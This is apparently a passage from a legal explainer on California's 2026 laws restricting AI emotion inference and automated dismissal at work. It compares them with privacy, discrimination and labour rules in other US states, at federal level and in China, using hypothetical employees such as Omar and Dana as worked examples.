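The law's wording on safety is ambiguous. It permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" they fall outside the ban. An employer could read this as permitting any safety tool, including headbands that track miners' brainwaves. An employee could reply that safety tools must also fall outside the ban. The April draft clearly supported the employee's reading, but a later draft, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), exempted safety tools outright. The enacted wording differs from both drafts, so a court may have to decide.

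### Who can enforce it

The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors can sue too. They can ask a court to stop the monitoring and to award punitive damages.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. For a company that secretly scores 1,000 employees on each of 260 working days in a year, the maximum would be $500 if the whole system counts as one violation, $500,000 if each employee counts as one, and $130 million if each daily score counts as one.

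Earlier drafts let employees sue. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right. The enacted text still mentions penalties that "an employee" may recover, and a separate California law lets workers sue over some labour violations on the state's behalf, so lawyers may test whether employees can still sue. If they cannot, an employee who discovers that her employer is scoring her has to persuade an official to act.

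### What the bill lost after April

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) analyses the April draft, which went much further. That draft would have covered tools with or without AI and protected independent contractors. It would also have banned inferences from the way people walk and inferences about protected activity, such as organising a union. Employers could have used facial recognition only to unlock devices or secure areas.

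The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that emotion software can misread cultural differences and repeat the biases in its training data. As an example, it said that software at MetLife and Humana call centres sent supervisors a report of which agents had received the most prompts. If so, the coffee cup on a tired agent's screen also counted towards a report to supervisors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, added that California's existing privacy law doesn't protect people who work for public bodies or small companies.

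Local governments feared that the draft would outlaw security cameras and identity badges, since these can unintentionally record protected activity. Business groups pointed out that a camera can't turn off automatically during a strike. They also wanted to keep tools that detect shouting, unsafe driving or inappropriate behaviour towards customers.

The objection about cameras was a good one, but it no longer applies because lawmakers removed the provision. The enacted ban also allows most of the tools on the business groups' list. For example, a shouting detector can respond to a loud noise without inferring that anyone is angry.

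### Is a resignation score a prediction of an "emotional state"?

The term probably doesn't cover an intention to resign. AB 1883 doesn't define it, but such an intention is a plan, and people make such plans for reasons that have little to do with mood, such as a partner's new job.

California's lawmakers also seem to distinguish intentions from emotions. *SB 947* (2026), by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes an early draft of another bill. That draft would have banned "predictive behavior analysis", and its definition of the term listed a worker's intentions and emotional state separately, which would have been unnecessary if one included the other.

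That ban would have covered resignation scores, and the committee's analysis mentions algorithms that predict whether workers will quit. By June, lawmakers had narrowed the ban to predictions that an employer meant to use in employment decisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The enacted law doesn't contain it. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that a 2025 bill also lost a similar provision.

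AB 1883 still forbids some ways of calculating resignation scores. As in Europe, an employer may not base a score even partly on facial valence. California also forbids using the mood of someone's messages. A vendor that calls employees with high scores "frustrated" would also make it easier to argue that its software predicts an emotional state.

### Tools that don't use AI

AB 1883 defines AI as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate an output. This clearly covers a neural network trained on labelled faces, but probably not a rule written by a person, such as flagging every message that contains "fed up". An employer might therefore be free to use a word list but not a more accurate trained model.

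The ban also does not cover a manager who watches webcam footage and guesses at Mei's mood. It probably does not cover a wristband that shows him her heart rate without interpreting it.

An employer might also argue, less convincingly, that neither its camera nor its software is a surveillance tool that uses AI, because the camera only records and a separate program draws the inferences. But the law covers "any system" that collects employee data, and the camera and program work together as one.

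### Limits on automated dismissal

Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on the same day. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says no other US state has such a ban.

If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the result before the employer acts on it. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on software and, if she asks, describe the data about her that it used.

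The corroboration can be weak, because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. Suppose a model gives Omar, the radiographer, a high score because of his absences, and his manager wants to dismiss him because of the score. She could check that the absence records are correct and call that corroboration, but this would only confirm the software's data, not its prediction that Omar would leave.

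The rules on proof help employees more. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The former Meta employees had no such help when they tried to rebut the company's account of its layoffs. However, the clause on proof refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, and an employer might argue that an ordinary dismissal is neither.

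SB 947 also forbids employers from using software to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". Employees have a legal right to resign, so Omar could argue that the provision covers an employer that predicts his resignation and punishes him for it. Tobey and colleagues call the provision unique and broadly worded, but lawmakers dropped the ban on predicting behaviour, which would weaken his argument.

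Newsom had vetoed a broader version, SB 7, in October 2025. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", which would have made employers tell staff before using even innocuous tools. SB 947 requires notice only after a decision, so under this law an employer could score staff for years without telling them. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

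### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulations partly fill this gap. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for rules on businesses that use automated technology for "significant decisions". These include decisions about pay, promotion, work assignments and termination, according to the employment lawyers Argento, Gordon and Ray in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking*. The rules mainly cover for-profit businesses with annual revenues above $26.6 million.

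These employers must explain the technology before using it, and tell anyone who asks how it reached a decision about them. Employees can sometimes opt out. But an employer can refuse to let them opt out of its use in pay decisions if the software works as intended and doesn't discriminate, or in dismissal decisions if the employer offers a proper appeal to a person.

An employer can avoid all of these duties by keeping a person meaningfully involved in the decision. That person must understand the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The table assumes that Omar works for a large, for-profit hospital in California.

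| What the manager does because of Omar's score | SB 947 | Privacy rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses him | Applies | Apply if nobody meaningfully reviews the score |
| Denies him a raise | Doesn't apply | Apply if nobody meaningfully reviews the score |
| Gives his place on an optional course to someone else | Doesn't apply | Probably don't apply |
| Asks him how work is going | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |

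A separate duty to assess risks began in January 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing* explains that it covers software that uses systematic observation to infer someone's "reliability, predispositions, behavior" and other traits. A resignation score based on continuous monitoring of email would probably require an assessment, but one based only on pay and length of service might not. Using personal data to train emotion recognition also requires an assessment, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*.

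If the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, the employer should not go ahead, but it makes this judgement itself and sends the agency only a summary unless the agency asks for more. Gordon and Argento point out in *Time for HR Professionals and In-House Employment Counsel to Add HR Data* that employers already doing such monitoring before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

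Since 2023, employees of these businesses have also been able to ask for their personal data. California law counts inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal data, so an employee who suspects she has a resignation score can ask to see it.

California also regulates discrimination by automated systems, as the California Civil Rights Department announced in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). An employer can be liable for a discriminatory effect it didn't intend, and a failure to test for bias can count against it, according to Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*. Employers must keep the systems' relevant outputs for four years, so Grace, the carer who was denied a raise because of her low score, might still be able to obtain the evidence.

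### Notice and consent in other states

Several states regulate parts of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center therefore exaggerated slightly when she told Merchant that there are "literally no rules of the road" for them (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026).

New York requires private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to give new staff written notice. Staff must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must display it. The attorney general can seek $500 for a first violation and up to $3,000 for a third. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. But a New York employer can comply by telling staff that it may monitor their email, without mentioning that software uses the messages to predict who will resign.

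Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's facial geometry. Using WELD's software in Illinois would probably have required this consent because the software matched faces to named employees. Using software that scores faces but can't identify anyone might not require it.

Employees can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, without proving any further harm. For 1,000 employees, that is $1 million to $5 million. The law's main weakness is that an employer may make consent a condition of employment, so Mei might have to choose between her privacy and her job.

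Since January 2026, Illinois has also required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, training, discipline and dismissal. This requirement applies when a manager uses resignation scores to decide whom to train.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader AI law that never came into force (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

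### Federal protections

The Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids employers from giving employees medical examinations or asking them about disabilities unless the examination or question is job-related and necessary for the business. In 2005, a federal appeals court ruled that a personality test capable of revealing mental illness was a medical examination, even though the employer had used it to choose people for promotion. An employee could make a similar argument about software that looks for signs of depression in her voice, though it would be harder to make about a general mood score. The Act also allows medical examinations in voluntary health programmes, an exception that could cover some wellbeing apps.

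Federal law also forbids employment practices that disproportionately harm people of one race or sex, unless the employer can show a business need. This could apply to emotion software that often wrongly labels Black employees' speech as angry. But to prove the disparity, an employee needs evidence about her colleagues' scores as well as her own. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so employees may have to bring their own lawsuits.

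The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors, including devices that analyse stress in the voice. It applies only when someone uses the results to judge honesty. An employer could therefore violate the Act by using voice software to detect lying, but not by using the same software to detect sadness.

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who act together to improve their conditions, even without a union, and can forbid surveillance aimed at such activity. The union federation's letter on AB 1883 mentions Perceptyx, a company that analyses staff surveys and claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" of groups likely to organise. In 2022, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, proposed stricter limits on electronic monitoring. Her successor withdrew the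 proposal in February 2025.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes growing tension over state AI regulation in the United States. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding.

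An executive order can't repeal a state law, and on 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still expected the California and Colorado rules to start on 1 January. If Congress overrode state AI laws, older rules on privacy, discrimination and notice might survive, since most apply whether or not an employer uses AI.

### An employee in a state with none of these laws

Suppose Dana works for a private company in a state without laws like those in California, New York or Illinois. She suspects that software is scanning her messages to predict whether she will leave. She can ask her employer, but it generally doesn't have to answer or show her the prediction. Her employer can usually dismiss her legally for planning to resign, because most American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid.

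Dana could sue for invasion of privacy, but courts generally find that employees can expect little privacy on a work computer, especially if a staff handbook mentions monitoring. She would have a better case if the company had hidden a camera in a changing room. Federal wiretapping law might also help if a hidden microphone recorded a private conversation without any participant's consent.

Dana's most practical option may be to talk to her colleagues. If several of them complain together about the monitoring, federal labour law will usually protect them from retaliation. They could also compare who received raises or lost training places, and look for a pattern by race, sex or disability. Without such a pattern or an inside source, she may never learn enough to bring a case.

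### What Chinese law requires

Article 13 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in effect since November 2021, allows employers to process personal data without consent if this is necessary for personnel management under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. China's Labour Contract Law requires employers to discuss with staff or their representatives any rules that directly affect employees' interests, and then publish those rules. An employer that kept its resignation scores secret could not easily meet these conditions.

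Even with properly adopted rules, the employer would have to show that the scores were necessary. It must also tell employees why and how it processes their data. Covert scoring is therefore very hard to reconcile with the text of the law, even though employers can sometimes process data without consent.

Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, including biometric and health data. An employer needs a specific purpose, a sufficient need for the data and strict safeguards. If it relies on consent, it must obtain separate consent for the sensitive data. It is less clear whether an employer that relies on personnel management instead also needs separate consent. The phrase "internal management" in WELD's yearly notice would be a poor description of a specific purpose.

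Cameras in public places may serve only public security, unless the people filmed separately consent to another use. This rule could protect a shop assistant from a security camera that also scores moods. An office closed to the public probably isn't a public place, so programmers working there may have to rely on the general rules.

Article 24 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. As in California, an employer can weaken this protection by having a manager make the final decision.

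China's rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025. Companies must assess the risks beforehand, keep facial data no longer than necessary, and generally store it on the recognition device without sending it over the internet. They may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. The rules define facial recognition as identifying people, so they would cover the part of WELD's system that matched faces to employees, but might not cover a camera that scored the mood of unidentified faces.

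### How Chinese law works in practice

Serious violations of China's privacy law can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. In 2022, regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws, including by collecting too much facial data from passengers. That case concerned customers, and there seems to be no public record of a Chinese regulator punishing an employer for scoring emotions or predicting resignations. Regulators announced no penalty after the publicity about Sangfor's software.

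Courts have sometimes accepted workplace cameras. In a Guangdong case, an employee put up umbrellas at her desk to protest an overhead camera. Her employer dismissed her, and the courts rejected her claim for compensation. A court might treat emotion scoring differently, because the dispute began before the privacy law took effect and the camera recorded her without scoring her emotions.

A Chinese employee who loses her job because of a resignation score may get more help from ordinary labour law. Unlike Dana's employer, hers needs a legally recognised reason to dismiss her, and planning to leave isn't one. If it can't prove a valid reason, she can seek reinstatement or twice the normal severance pay. The employer might claim that she broke its rules by looking at job sites during working hours, but it would then have to show that the breach was serious, and it might have to reveal how it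 knew about her browsing.
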